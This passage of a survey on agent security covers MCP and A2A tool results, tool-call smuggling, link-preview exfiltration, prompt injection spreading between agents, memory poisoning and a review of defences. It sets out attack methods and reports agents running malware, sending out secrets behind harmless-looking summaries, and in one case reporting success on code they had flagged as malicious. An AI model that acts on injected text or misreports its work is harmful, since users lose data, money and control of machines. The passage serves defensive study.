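The closest match outside LangChain is in Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The news site Forkast reports that researchers found a critical flaw in the framework's checkpoint feature, which an attacker could reach through prompt injection. One user could plant hostile data in a saved session. When another user rewound the session to an earlier point, code hidden in that data would run and give the attacker control of the machine's command line.

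Microsoft fixed the flaw before the framework's general release and paid a $10,000 bounty. The flaw never received a CVE, so anyone counting only CVEs will miss it.

The agent framework AG2 had a problem more like LangGraph's February flaw. Aikido (2026) explains that AG2's default cache could store objects on disk and rebuild them with pickle. Anyone able to change those files could run code when AG2 read them. This behaviour came from a general-purpose caching library that AG2 installed automatically. In version 0.12.0, AG2's developers made that library optional and made an in-memory cache the default when the library is not installed.

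Data from another agent can also lead to code execution without a loader. In August 2026, IBM disclosed a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, that affected the public address where it receives requests from other agents. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that a remote attacker could run code if the address was enabled and an agent was available through it without a login. The cause was code injection, which Langflow's restrictions on running code had failed to prevent.

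## Tool results and structured outputs: what a schema checks

The LangChain and LangGraph flaws mostly involved saved data, but agents also exchange data while they work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a public format for exchanges between an agent and its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is one for exchanges between agents. Neither has a standard field specifying which class the receiver should build, so software that follows them can avoid the classic loader flaw, but the model still reads the text inside the messages.

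### The Model Context Protocol

In MCP, a program called a server offers tools. The client, which is the agent's software, calls the tools and passes their results to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the current rules, dated 28 July 2026. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema that lists the expected fields and their types. It can also have an output schema.

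A tool result can hold data in two fields. The `content` field contains text, images, audio or links to files. The `structuredContent` field contains a JSON value, which has to match the output schema if there is one. Since a change to the Model Context Protocol, this can be any JSON value, even a single string.

A server that returns a structured value should also put a copy in `content` as text, so that older clients can use it. The output schema covers only the structured version. In one of the specification's examples, a tool that lists users returns a list of records in the structured field and an English sentence in `content`. A client that validates the records but gives the model the sentence has not checked what the model reads. Error messages are also free text, and clients should show the model any that could help it correct a failed call.

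In the MCP specification, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A server must return structured results that match its output schema, but the client is only advised to check them. Servers must also "sanitize tool outputs", though the specification doesn't define what to remove. The stricter rules therefore apply to the server, and a hostile server will ignore them.

Under the Model Context Protocol's general principles, developers should treat tools as arbitrary code execution and distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. These descriptions include annotations, which are optional hints such as whether a tool only reads data. In a March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. It adds that in practice most clients trust a server because the user chose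 to install it.

That decision provides little information about the individual results. A trustworthy email server will still deliver a stranger's message, including any instructions in it. The March post recommends treating anything that counts as external to a tool as possibly untrusted. At that time, a working group that included Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet decided whether results should carry their own annotations.

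A short string in a result can matter for security. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the July version of the protocol removed sessions, so each request has to make sense by itself. A server that needs to remember a shopping basket can give the model a name for the basket, which the model repeats in later calls. The protocol treats the name as an ordinary string. The specification therefore advises servers that require a login to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket.

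### Agent2Agent

Google launched A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version appeared in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Under the A2A specification, a message has a role, which identifies the sender, and one or more parts. Each part contains exactly one of text, the bytes of a file, a web address for a file, or data, which can be any JSON value. The field's name shows which kind it is, so it works like a type marker with four permitted values, none of which can name a class.

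Agents return finished work as artifacts, which are made of the same kinds of parts. Each task also has a status, such as working, completed or failed, chosen from a fixed list. An agent can state that it returns JSON, but A2A has no standard place for an output schema like MCP's. Agents that need typed fields inside their data have to agree on them separately, for example through a protocol extension.

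A2A places more binding duties on the receiver than MCP does. Agents must validate all input parameters, check content against the protocol's schema and sanitize user-provided content to prevent injection attacks. The schema check covers the outer structure of a message, such as whether each part contains exactly one kind of content. Neither specification includes a method for recognising a harmful sentence.

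| | MCP tool result | A2A message |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the protocol | Kind of each content item, error flag | Sender's role, kind of each part |
| Typed by a further schema | Structured content, if the tool has an output schema | Data parts, if the agents agree on a schema |
| Free text | Text items, error messages, most strings in structured content | Text parts, most strings in data parts |
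| Receiver's duty | Should validate results | Must validate and sanitize content |

An agent publishes an agent card, a public document that describes its skills and gives the address for requests. The card's descriptions and examples are free text. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that this text enters the reading model's context, and advises treating an unsigned card as untrusted input. Signing is optional, but clients should check a signature if there is one. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that a signature lets the client confirm that the card came from the domain it claims. It doesn't show that the descriptions are true, since a dishonest agent can sign its own card.

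### A valid tool result

Suppose the teapot shop's agent asks a delivery company's tool about a parcel and receives this structured result:

```
days_late:  3
status:     delayed
note:       please ring the customer before Friday
```

The output schema requires `days_late` to be a whole number, `status` to be "on time", "delayed" or "lost", and `note` to be text. The result is valid. A validator would reject "three" for `days_late` or "misplaced" for `status`, but it would accept any text for `note`.

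Validation can't establish whether the parcel is really three days late. A false value in a typed field may do more harm than a misleading note. If the agent automatically refunds customers for lost parcels, a malicious server can trigger a refund just by returning "lost".

The validator also can't check whether the agent should follow the note, because the type "text" doesn't record who wrote it or what the shop asked its agent to do. A schema can reduce the room for instructions. A field with three permitted values can't hold a sentence, and some systems use such fields to limit what reaches an agent with powerful tools. But restricting the delivery company's note this way would make it less useful, because it could no longer describe problems that nobody listed in advance.

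#### Constrained generation

Schemas can also control what a model writes. In constrained generation, the provider's software typically excludes any next token that would break the schema. Providers often call the result "structured output". This is different from MCP's structured content, which any server can produce with or without a model.

In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) asked six commercial models to call a tool with an optional field, and five omitted the field in all 40 calls. With OpenAI's strict mode, which constrains generation, the calls were always complete. Strict mode guarantees only the call's shape and types, and only when the call is generated, since software that handles it later can change it.

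A model can also copy hostile text into a well-formed record without obeying it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave models documents that contained either an instruction or a test string. Qwen3.8-27B never followed the instruction in 25 trials, but it copied the test string into its tool call in 19 of another 25. A second agent reading that output would have received the string in a valid field.

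The schema itself may come from an attacker. In another test, the researchers imitated a legitimate file-reading tool and added a required field to its public schema. The field collected the name of the user's workstation in 29 of 30 trials, with the help of a shared note that the agent read. The models filled in the field because it appeared in the schema as part of the task.

### Instructions in link previews

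Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link a user mentions and add the page's title and description to the context. A preview fits easily into a schema, since a title is just a string. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent does when such strings contain instructions.

The eBay researchers built an agent on a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and ran everything on their own machines. The user always asked the agent to summarize a web page. The agent's context contained made-up secrets, and the page contained an instruction to send them to a server that simulated the attacker's.

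They varied three things. The instruction was in the page's title, description, body or link text. The link led to the page directly or through redirects. The instruction asked for the secret in one request or in pieces across several. With 30 runs of each combination, the total was

$$4 \times 2 \times 2 \times 30 = 480$$

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%): 238 of 240 when the attack required a single request, and 185 of 240 when it required several. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary shown to the user looked harmless, so the paper calls the problem "silent egress" (egress is outgoing network traffic). The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

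The software cut each field to 500 characters, which left plenty of room for an instruction. A schema with that length limit would therefore have accepted the same text.

Lan and colleagues then compared defences in a setting where the undefended agent always contacted the server. Wrapping the web text in tags, with a warning that everything inside was untrusted data, made no difference in 30 runs. With a list of permitted domains enforced outside the model, the agent still attempted a request in every run, but every request was blocked. The researchers caution that a real attacker might send the data through a permitted site.

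The 88% figure comes from a test of one model, with minimal developer instructions and the secret in plain view, so it is not an estimate for agents in general. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models might be more vulnerable, because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's results don't clearly support this. Llama-3.3-70B followed the instruction in their document in all 25 trials, whereas the newer Qwen3.8-27B never did. The eBay experiment is better evidence of how the attack works than of how often it would succeed elsewhere.

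### Role and tool-call markers

The tags in the eBay experiment were ordinary text that the developers had added. Chat models also have role markers. The software running the model inserts these to separate the developer's instructions, the user's request and tool results.

Models also mark tool calls in the text they write. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz explain that the model writes a call's arguments as text. The provider's software, or a program such as vLLM that runs models locally, turns that text into an object that other programs can use.

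The markers for tool calls and roles resemble type markers in serialized data, because they sit inside the stream and indicate how to treat what comes next. The match is close for tool calls, since ordinary code finds the marker and applies fixed rules, much as a loader does. It is looser for roles, where models are trained to give the developer's instructions more weight than a tool result, but no code enforces this.

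In both cases, the surrounding software has to prevent outside text from being mistaken for a marker. LangChain's serialization code had to do the same for its "lc" key. Even if the software does this, the delivery company's note could still look like a request without a special marker.

Role labels can also change meaning between formats. In A2A, the role "user" means only that a message came from the client, which may be an agent. If the receiving software copies that label into its model's chat format, the model will receive another agent's words as a user's request.

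### Two readings of one tool call

Several programs may parse a tool call before anything happens. Two of them matter most for security. The guard decides whether to allow the call, and the executor carries it out. If both receive the same bytes $b$, they should satisfy

$$\text{guard}(b) = \text{executor}(b)$$

for every call the guard approves. Otherwise the guard may approve one action while the executor performs another. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz call the deliberate use of such differences tool-call smuggling. Picklescan had a similar weakness, because it had to predict how a separate loader would read a file.

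The differences arise because JSON leaves some choices to the programs that read it. Its standard says only that the names in an object "SHOULD be unique". If a name appears twice, one program may keep the first value, another may keep the last, and a third may reject the whole call. Programs also differ on whether capital letters matter in field names, whether to convert text to a number, and whether to fill in missing values. Each choice can be reasonable, so testing one program alone won't reveal these differences.

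Researchers tested 12 parser configurations and five schema validators. Among the parsers in actual use, 43 of 55 pairs gave different results on at least one input with repeated or disguised field names. No pair differed on ordinary inputs. On 21 of 22 inputs where the type or size of a value was in question, one of two official MCP development kits accepted the input and the other rejected it.

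The same study also covered the schemas of 5,778 tools from 106 MCP servers. Of the 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 (11.9%) gave different results in different components. In all but 17 of these cases, the difference was whether a component filled in default values. This matters only if the guard's decision depends on those values, so the count doesn't show that 558 tools were open to attack.

The researchers built attacks with real executors to show that some differences were dangerous. In one, the guard approved cancelling the user's own flight reservation, but the executor cancelled another customer's. The audit log recorded only the approved cancellation. A person who approves calls by hand can be misled in the same way, because the screen shows one program's reading of the call. MCP's advice to show users a tool's inputs before calling it therefore helps only if the executor reads those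 inputs the same way.

That attack required someone to alter the call on its way to the guard. An attacker who controls only what the model reads has fewer options. None of the ten models the researchers tested reproduced the ambiguous field names in the call itself, but the models did copy them when an argument was supposed to contain JSON text. The researchers replayed 84 such calls through a guard and an executor written in different languages, and the two disagreed on 82. In the survey, 24 tools had descriptions that called for JSON text in an argument.

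Fixing individual programs has had mixed results. MCP's official Go SDK once ignored capitalization when matching field names, which could make it run a different call from the one a guard had approved (CVE-2026-27896). Its developers switched parsers to fix this, but the new parser introduced a different mismatch, which a later version removed.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz propose a shared parse instead:

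1. One program parses the original call, including any argument that the operator has marked as JSON text.
2. It keeps only the fields in the approved schema and fills in any missing defaults.
3. The guard checks the resulting object.
4. The executor runs that same object. If it is on another machine, the guard first seals the object and the call's ID cryptographically, and the executor verifies the seal.

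The researchers tried 7,412 crafted inputs. Without a defence, 361 of them ran the attacker's action on one combination of guard and executor. Strict schema validation reduced this only to 352, because nearly all the successful inputs fit the schema. None succeeded against the shared parse, which also stopped the researchers' other attacks. It blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls.

To adopt the shared parse, operators would have to mark which arguments contain JSON text, because none of the schemas in the survey does so. The researchers want MCP to require these marks and to reject calls that can be read in more than one way.

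Their repair ensures that the executor runs the call the guard approved, but the guard can still approve a call it should have rejected. If a false "lost" status led the shop's agent to request a refund, the guard might well approve it, and the executor would then pay the approved amount.

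## Messages and memories: instructions that pass from agent to agent

Even when every program reads a message the same way, the message can carry a stranger's instruction from one agent to another. Suppose the teapot shop uses three agents. One reads customers' emails, another coordinates the work, and a third issues refunds. The division looks safe, because the agent that reads outside text can't spend money. But a demand in an email could still reach the refund agent:

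1. A customer writes that the shop has agreed to a refund and needs to send it today. The shop has agreed to nothing.
2. The email agent summarises the message and lists the refund as something the shop still has to do.
3. The coordinator, which hasn't seen the email, takes the summary as a colleague's account of the facts.
4. The coordinator asks the refund agent to pay.
5. The refund agent receives a normal request from the agent that usually gives it work, and pays.

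An ordinary summary has given the customer's words a false label, much as LangChain's loader flaw could. No parser has made a mistake, and every message can match its schema.

This makes the refund agent a confused deputy, because a customer who can't issue refunds has tricked it into using its authority to issue one. Hardy described the problem in 1988. Muruaga points out in *Bounded Agents* (2026) that an injected instruction is a risk only if the agent has the authority to carry it out, so tighter limits on authority also limit the damage.

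The chain can break at any step, because an agent may ignore the demand or garble it. If $q_i$ is the chance that agent $i$ passes on a usable version of an instruction it has received, the chance that the instruction gets through $n$ agents is

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

If five agents in a row each pass on an instruction 90% of the time, it gets through all five about 59% of the time. A gadget chain is more reliable, because a program generally does the same thing each time it is given the same data.

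Protecting each agent separately may not be enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three GPT-5.2 agents and protected each one with CaMeL, which keeps the model that plans the agent's actions from seeing the data that tools return. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the details to an outside address as well.

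The database agent and the coordinator followed the same plans as they did without the planted text. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added an email to the outside address. Each agent had applied its protection correctly, but the notification agent had no way to distinguish which words had come from the database. Jenkins had a similar gap when a second loader opened a `SignedObject` without applying the blocklist.

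### The first experiments

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested whether hostile text could copy itself along a line of agents. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the text, and the others had jobs such as summarising or editing what they received. All ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers paired each of 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, links to malware and manipulated content), for 360 combinations, and tested data theft separately.

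The control was text that made the first agent pass a single instruction to the second without copying the whole text. When every agent could see the full conversation, the self-copying version succeeded more often than the control, by 13.92% with GPT-4o and 209% with GPT-3.5. For data theft, however, the control did better once there were more than three agents, because the theft required several agents to cooperate and copying the text gave them more to get wrong.

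When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the success rate of the self-copying text fell by about 20%. Under the same condition, the control rarely got past the second agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports that, overall, the self-copying attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time with GPT-4o.

The attack failed more often against GPT-3.5 than against GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5 more often did nothing or made errors, which is not a sign of better judgement. GPT-4o was better at ignoring the attack's instructions, but also better at carrying them out when it did not ignore them.

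Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. One agent started with the hostile text, which reached all the agents in a town of 10 by turn 4.7 on average, and in a town of 50 by about turn 11. The researchers had put the text directly into the first agent's standing instructions, so the simulation measures how fast the text spreads after a successful attack, but not how hard that first attack would be.

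#### False error reports

Triedman and colleagues tested a less conspicuous method on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led to a false error message, which said that the system had to run a file to read it. The agent that opened the page reported the error. The coordinator, trying to complete the user's request, then had another agent run the file, which would have given the attacker control of the computer.

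This exploits a good coordinator's tendency to read error reports and try another approach. Telling it to ignore the reports would make it worse at ordinary work.

The researchers ran each combination of framework, coordinator, model, error message and user request ten times. The attack through a web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and coordinator. These are the paper's reported averages across models, but in most cases averaging the rates it lists for individual models gives a somewhat higher figure.

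GPT-4o never ran the harmful code in control runs where a user asked for it outright, but it did so in 58% to 90% of runs where the request came through the false error. Injection texts from earlier research, also tested as a control, almost never worked. The two Gemini models, however, ran the code about 40% of the time when a user simply asked, so much of the problem with them was a general tendency to run dangerous code.

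In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning next to it, but told the coordinator that its task had succeeded. The coordinator then ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some instead, with a comment saying not to execute it. A third agent executed it. One agent's refusal therefore protected the user only if the other agents were told of it and stopped.

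### A weaker model reads the evidence

Newer models are much better at resisting injected instructions, at least when they work alone. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. An attacker may succeed more often with a false statement than with a command.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this with two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can both hand part of a job to a cheaper model. The researchers wrote 180 short fictional facts, such as who had designed an object, and stored them as files. They then added forged records that supported a wrong answer and left the true ones in place.

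Each forgery had two signs that a careful reader could notice. Its date was earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a line that every genuine record had. The researchers counted a failure only if the system gave the right answer without the forgery and the wrong answer with it. They compared a strong coordinator reading the files itself with one relying on a sub-agent's report. The table gives failures out of 180:

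| Product and forgery | Strong coordinator reads | Weaker model works alone | Weaker sub-agent reports | Equally strong sub-agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several forgeries together | 99 | – | 122 | – |
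| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

The first two rows show the effect most clearly. Each kind of forgery fooled Opus 5, the coordinator in Claude Code, once when it read the files itself, but the two kinds fooled it 20 and 75 times when it relied on the smaller Haiku 4.5 to read them. Delegation alone did not cause the failures, since none occurred with an equally strong sub-agent or with a weaker one reading files without a forgery.

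The paper's title doesn't fully fit the results in the lower rows. Codex's strong coordinator accepted the correction notice in 172 of 180 cases without help from any weaker agent. When the researchers removed the two warning signs from that notice, the strong coordinators in both products almost always accepted it. The weak sub-agent therefore made a large difference only where the stronger model would have caught the forgery.

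Wang and Mannby could also read the reports that Claude Code's sub-agents sent. When Opus 5 read the combined forgeries itself, it always mentioned that the forged record lacked proper evidence of its origin. The weaker sub-agent included that warning in only 96 of 180 reports. The system failed after 64% of the reports without the warning (54 of 84) and 22% of those with it (21 of 96). This fits the idea that a summary can remove the detail a careful reader needs. But in the test with the archivist's note, reports without the warning were no more likely to lead to a failure, so lost warnings can't be the whole explanation.

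The researchers made checking harder for the coordinator in Claude Code by removing its tools for reading files, so it had to rely on the report. In normal use, it could have opened the record. In a smaller test, the researchers told a coordinator to open the record, and it made no errors in 40 trials. The attack also failed in a code repository, where checking a claim takes a single search.

The original evidence matters even more further along a chain. In a simulation, Wang and Mannby had one agent mislead a second, which then reported to a third. They tested five models as the third agent, and together the models repeated 751 of the second agent's 757 errors. When the models also received the original record, they made no errors in 780 trials.

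### Whether agents trust other agents more

To find out whether a model gives other agents more trust than people or web pages, researchers have to change the sender and keep everything else the same. The best-known comparison doesn't quite do that. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make 18 models install malware by three routes:

| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once |
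|---|---|
| A user's request | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| A request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Three models that had resisted the document gave in when another agent made the request. But the researchers counted a model as vulnerable if a single run succeeded, and they gave each model up to 18 runs per route. If each run has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 18 is

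$$1 - (1 - p)^{18}$$

At $p$ = 10%, that is already 85%. This kind of table can't show whether a model complies occasionally or always.

The receiving agent was also unusual in that its only role was to execute instructions from other agents. It may have obeyed more because of that role than because it trusted its peers. Some real systems give agents this role, so the result is still a warning about how developers divide up the work. Five of the models recognised a user's request as malicious and carried it out anyway, which suggests that a lack of suspicion was only part of the problem.

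Wang and Mannby sent the same false report by two routes. Models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. Both senders were agents, so the difference came from how the report arrived. A coordinator requests a sub-agent's result in order to use it, whereas a peer's message may look more like an opinion.

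In the same researchers' simulations, the newest models were the least likely to give way to another agent's unsupported claim. Claude Opus 5 never did, but it accepted a forged document in 91% of trials. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave way to the claim in 58% of trials and accepted the document in 25%. Across 18 models, those that were harder to mislead with an unsupported claim tended to be easier to mislead with a document.

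Other studies also cast doubt on the idea that models place special trust in other agents. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models answers that supposedly came from friends, human experts or other models. The models followed the human experts most, even when the experts were wrong. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that when requests claimed authority, 16 models acted on them at similar rates regardless of the named sender.

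Attacks on groups of agents have no typical success rate. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to extract a secret from agents in a group chat mostly failed. One agent revealed it, but the other two didn't repeat it. In a small test over the A2A protocol, one prompt failed in all five trials, then succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a 12.9% attack success rate for unprotected agents across five models, and *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports 31.2% for a six-agent system. These studies used different tasks and attacks, so their figures can't be used to rank the systems.

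In these experiments, the receiving agent's job matters, and so does whether a claim looks like a finding that the agent requested. Developers decide both when they design the system. The results give little support to the idea that models simply trust agents more than people. Adding the sender's name to each message is a weaker remedy. When Lee and Tiwari made no other change, the attack succeeded only 5% less often.

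### Memories that outlast the conversation

An agent that saves what it reads can act on hostile text long after the original message is gone. Siu and colleagues call this memory poisoning. Detecting it requires knowing where each memory came from, but most agents don't record this reliably, and Siu and colleagues note that a defence must often infer it. If the teapot shop's email agent saves a customer's false claim about a refund as a fact, the note may no longer show that the claim came from the customer.

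Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, describes how the same problem can arise without malice. An agent guesses from an unfinished conversation that a customer has a particular plan, and saves the guess. Days later the memory system returns it with a record number and a date, so it looks like the result of a lookup, though nobody has checked it.

To isolate the effect of that packaging, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a simple task. The model had to state which of three code words belonged to an item, or abstain if it lacked a basis for answering. The conversation contained a false claim about the item. The table shows how often the model repeated it:

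| Form of the false claim | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier statement | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | – |
| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | – | – |
| Ordinary text, announced in advance | – | – | 60 of 60 |

The first two studies suggest that a tool result has special authority. The third, which used a different set-up, casts doubt on that explanation. The user told the model in advance to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and the model believed the ordinary text every time. It may have done so because the user had presented that record as material for the task. The experiment covers one model and one artificial task, and the rate for tool results halved between two runs four days apart.

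The "unchecked" label did not reduce errors. It also made the model less likely to use true records, which it accepted in 3 of 12 trials with the label and 11 of 12 without it. A tool that could look up the correct code was far more effective. When Bronder gave the model this tool in a separate run, the model used it in all 144 conversations and always answered correctly.

#### Planting a memory and getting an agent to use it

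An attacker who targets an agent's memory has to get malicious text saved there and then get the agent to retrieve it. In AgentPoison (2024) and MINJA (2025), two early attacks of this kind, malicious records in an agent's long-term memory changed its later behaviour. How realistic such attacks are depends largely on how the attacker gets the records into memory.

Retrieval can be an obstacle too. In the simulated town, each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were. A language model rated their importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the hostile text an average of 1.94, and the attack died out after about three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a sentence addressed to the rating model, the score rose to 10 and the text spread through the town. The memory system had let the attacker's text influence whether the agents kept using it.

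In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied the planting and use of hostile instructions in current products. They set up a workspace for a fictional software engineer and tested Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Both products keep instructions in text files, some of which load automatically at the start of each session, while others are read only if the agent decides to read them. Each hostile instruction was meant to steal login credentials, use a tool without permission, or promote a brand.

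The researchers tested single sessions and longer sequences. In a sequence, the user gave the agent a task that could trigger the hostile instruction, then an unrelated task during which the agent might tidy its files, and then another task that could trigger an attack. The sequences showed whether the agent obeyed the instruction and whether the instruction was still there after the agent tidied its files.

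Outside text rarely made the agents rewrite their own memory files. But once a hostile instruction was in a file, it could affect the current session and later ones. The attacks' success rate varied widely with the product, the model and the attacker's aim. The researchers warn against directly comparing success rates across the three aims, because they put the instruction for each aim in a different file, wherever it would look most natural.

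Their main tests therefore start after the hardest step, with the attacker's text already in the file. LangGraph's March flaw likewise required an attacker to be able to alter the stored checkpoints first. Gadgil and colleagues describe some plausible ways for the text to get into the file. An attacker might exploit an ordinary security flaw, or a user might copy a ready-made instruction file from a public site without reading all of it. Many developers share such files, much as they share AI models.

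#### Text that copies itself into memory

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used both messages and memory against OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to chat services. OpenClaw loads a set of text files into the model's context at the start of every session, and the agent can edit those files. In the attack, a message led an agent to save hostile text in its start-up instructions. The agent then acted on the text in its next session and passed it to other agents in shared chats.

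The researchers ran the unmodified program on an isolated network with five models, three ways of delivering the text and three harmful tasks. In 2,250 trials, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. It succeeded most often, 82% of the time, when the text was delivered through a skill, an add-on that users install to give the agent new abilities. The text spread from agent to agent for up to five hops.

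Instructions usually stopped spreading from agent to agent because the models reworded them until they no longer worked. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found a similar limit for text that spreads through agents' memories and shared files. Getting into the first agent was the main obstacle, and the spread weakened whenever an infected agent failed to copy the instructions. An attacker can avoid these copying failures by having agents pass along a link to the original text, but then the defender has an outside server to find and block.

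OpenClaw already had a sandbox, which isolates an agent's actions from the rest of the computer, and the sandbox stopped the AgentWorm attack completely. But users had to turn it on, as with LangGraph's strict mode, and Zhang, Wei and colleagues found that almost none of the public configurations they examined used effective controls.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

Attackers have already poisoned the memory of deployed agents. Gadgil and colleagues cite ToxicSkills, a report by the security company Snyk about a campaign that used malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. The skills changed the files that hold an agent's personality and memories so that the attacker's instructions would persist. The campaign relied on people installing add-ons, as attacks with malicious pickle files relied on people downloading models.

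Cisco researchers demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that Gadgil and colleagues also describe. A malicious software package changed the product's memory files and a setting that runs when the user submits a prompt. The change affected every project and survived a reboot. Anthropic blocked that route in version 2.1.50.

In both cases, the hostile text got in through software that somebody had installed. Neither involved one agent getting another to spread it, as happened in the AgentWorm laboratory experiments. An investigator might struggle to recognise such a case. In every successful document attack that Lupinacci and colleagues ran, the agent installed the malware and still answered the user correctly.

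## Filters and model training against injected instructions

The refund demand in the customer's email would do no harm if software removed it before the email agent read it, or if the model ignored it. Developers have tried both. They run classifiers that flag suspicious text, put delimiters around outside text to mark it as data, and train models to rank instructions by source. These defenses are the closest thing agents have to sanitizers, code that inspects, escapes or removes dangerous content before a program uses it.

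### Why escaping does not carry over

Escaping works when a parser follows an exact grammar. In SQL an apostrophe ends a text value, so input containing one can break a database command, whether it comes from a customer called O'Brien or an attacker. Software can prevent this by doubling the apostrophe, which the database then reads as one ordinary character within the text. LangChain's escaping of its reserved key relies on the same principle. A programmer can prove from the grammar that such escaping works, without knowing what attackers will try.

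No grammar defines which words a model will treat as an instruction, so developers have no special character to escape, as they do with quotation marks in SQL. David C argues that detection, marking and training all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. Developers can measure how often such a defence fails against particular attacks, but they can't prove that it will stop every attack. David C therefore thinks that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases. Attackers can reword a sentence endlessly, much as they kept finding Java classes that were missing from blocklists.

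### What each defence assumes

A classifier is typically a small language model trained on harmless text and known injections. It scores a web page or tool result before the agent reads it, and the software withholds anything too suspicious. Some classifiers check the agent's output instead. Unlike a list of phrases, a classifier can recognise a reworded attack, but it relies on attacks looking different from ordinary text. "Please ring the customer before Friday" is a normal note from a delivery company but could be part of a fraud if it came from someone else. Like a pickle scanner, a classifier also has to predict what a separate program will do with the input.

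With delimiters, the model still determines whether injected instructions are followed. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside data. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text as a reminder. Both depend on the model giving more weight to these cues than to a persuasive sentence in the data. In the eBay experiment with link previews, adding tags and a warning made no difference.

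Training is meant to make the model itself more reliable. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which gives system messages the most authority, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's request and tool results. The model learns to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict, and is rewarded during training for resisting malicious inputs. The paper warns that collections of attacks are small, so a model can learn to resist those examples and remain vulnerable to new ones.

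Ranking instructions by source also requires identifying the source correctly. In the refund example, the customer's demand reaches the refund agent as a request from the coordinator, so the agent could still pay even if it ranked its instructions perfectly.

### Twelve defences retested

Tests of these defences are either fixed or adaptive. A fixed test uses attacks written before anyone saw the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defended system responds and can try a different attack.

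*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its rules.

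The researchers grouped the defences into four families. Three of them, prompting, training and filtering, correspond to the approaches above. The fourth relies on information that the attacker isn't supposed to have. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, the outside text probably caused it. Data Sentinel gives a checking model the suspect text and a secret key to repeat, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key.

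The table shows results for eight defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. All rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Family | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
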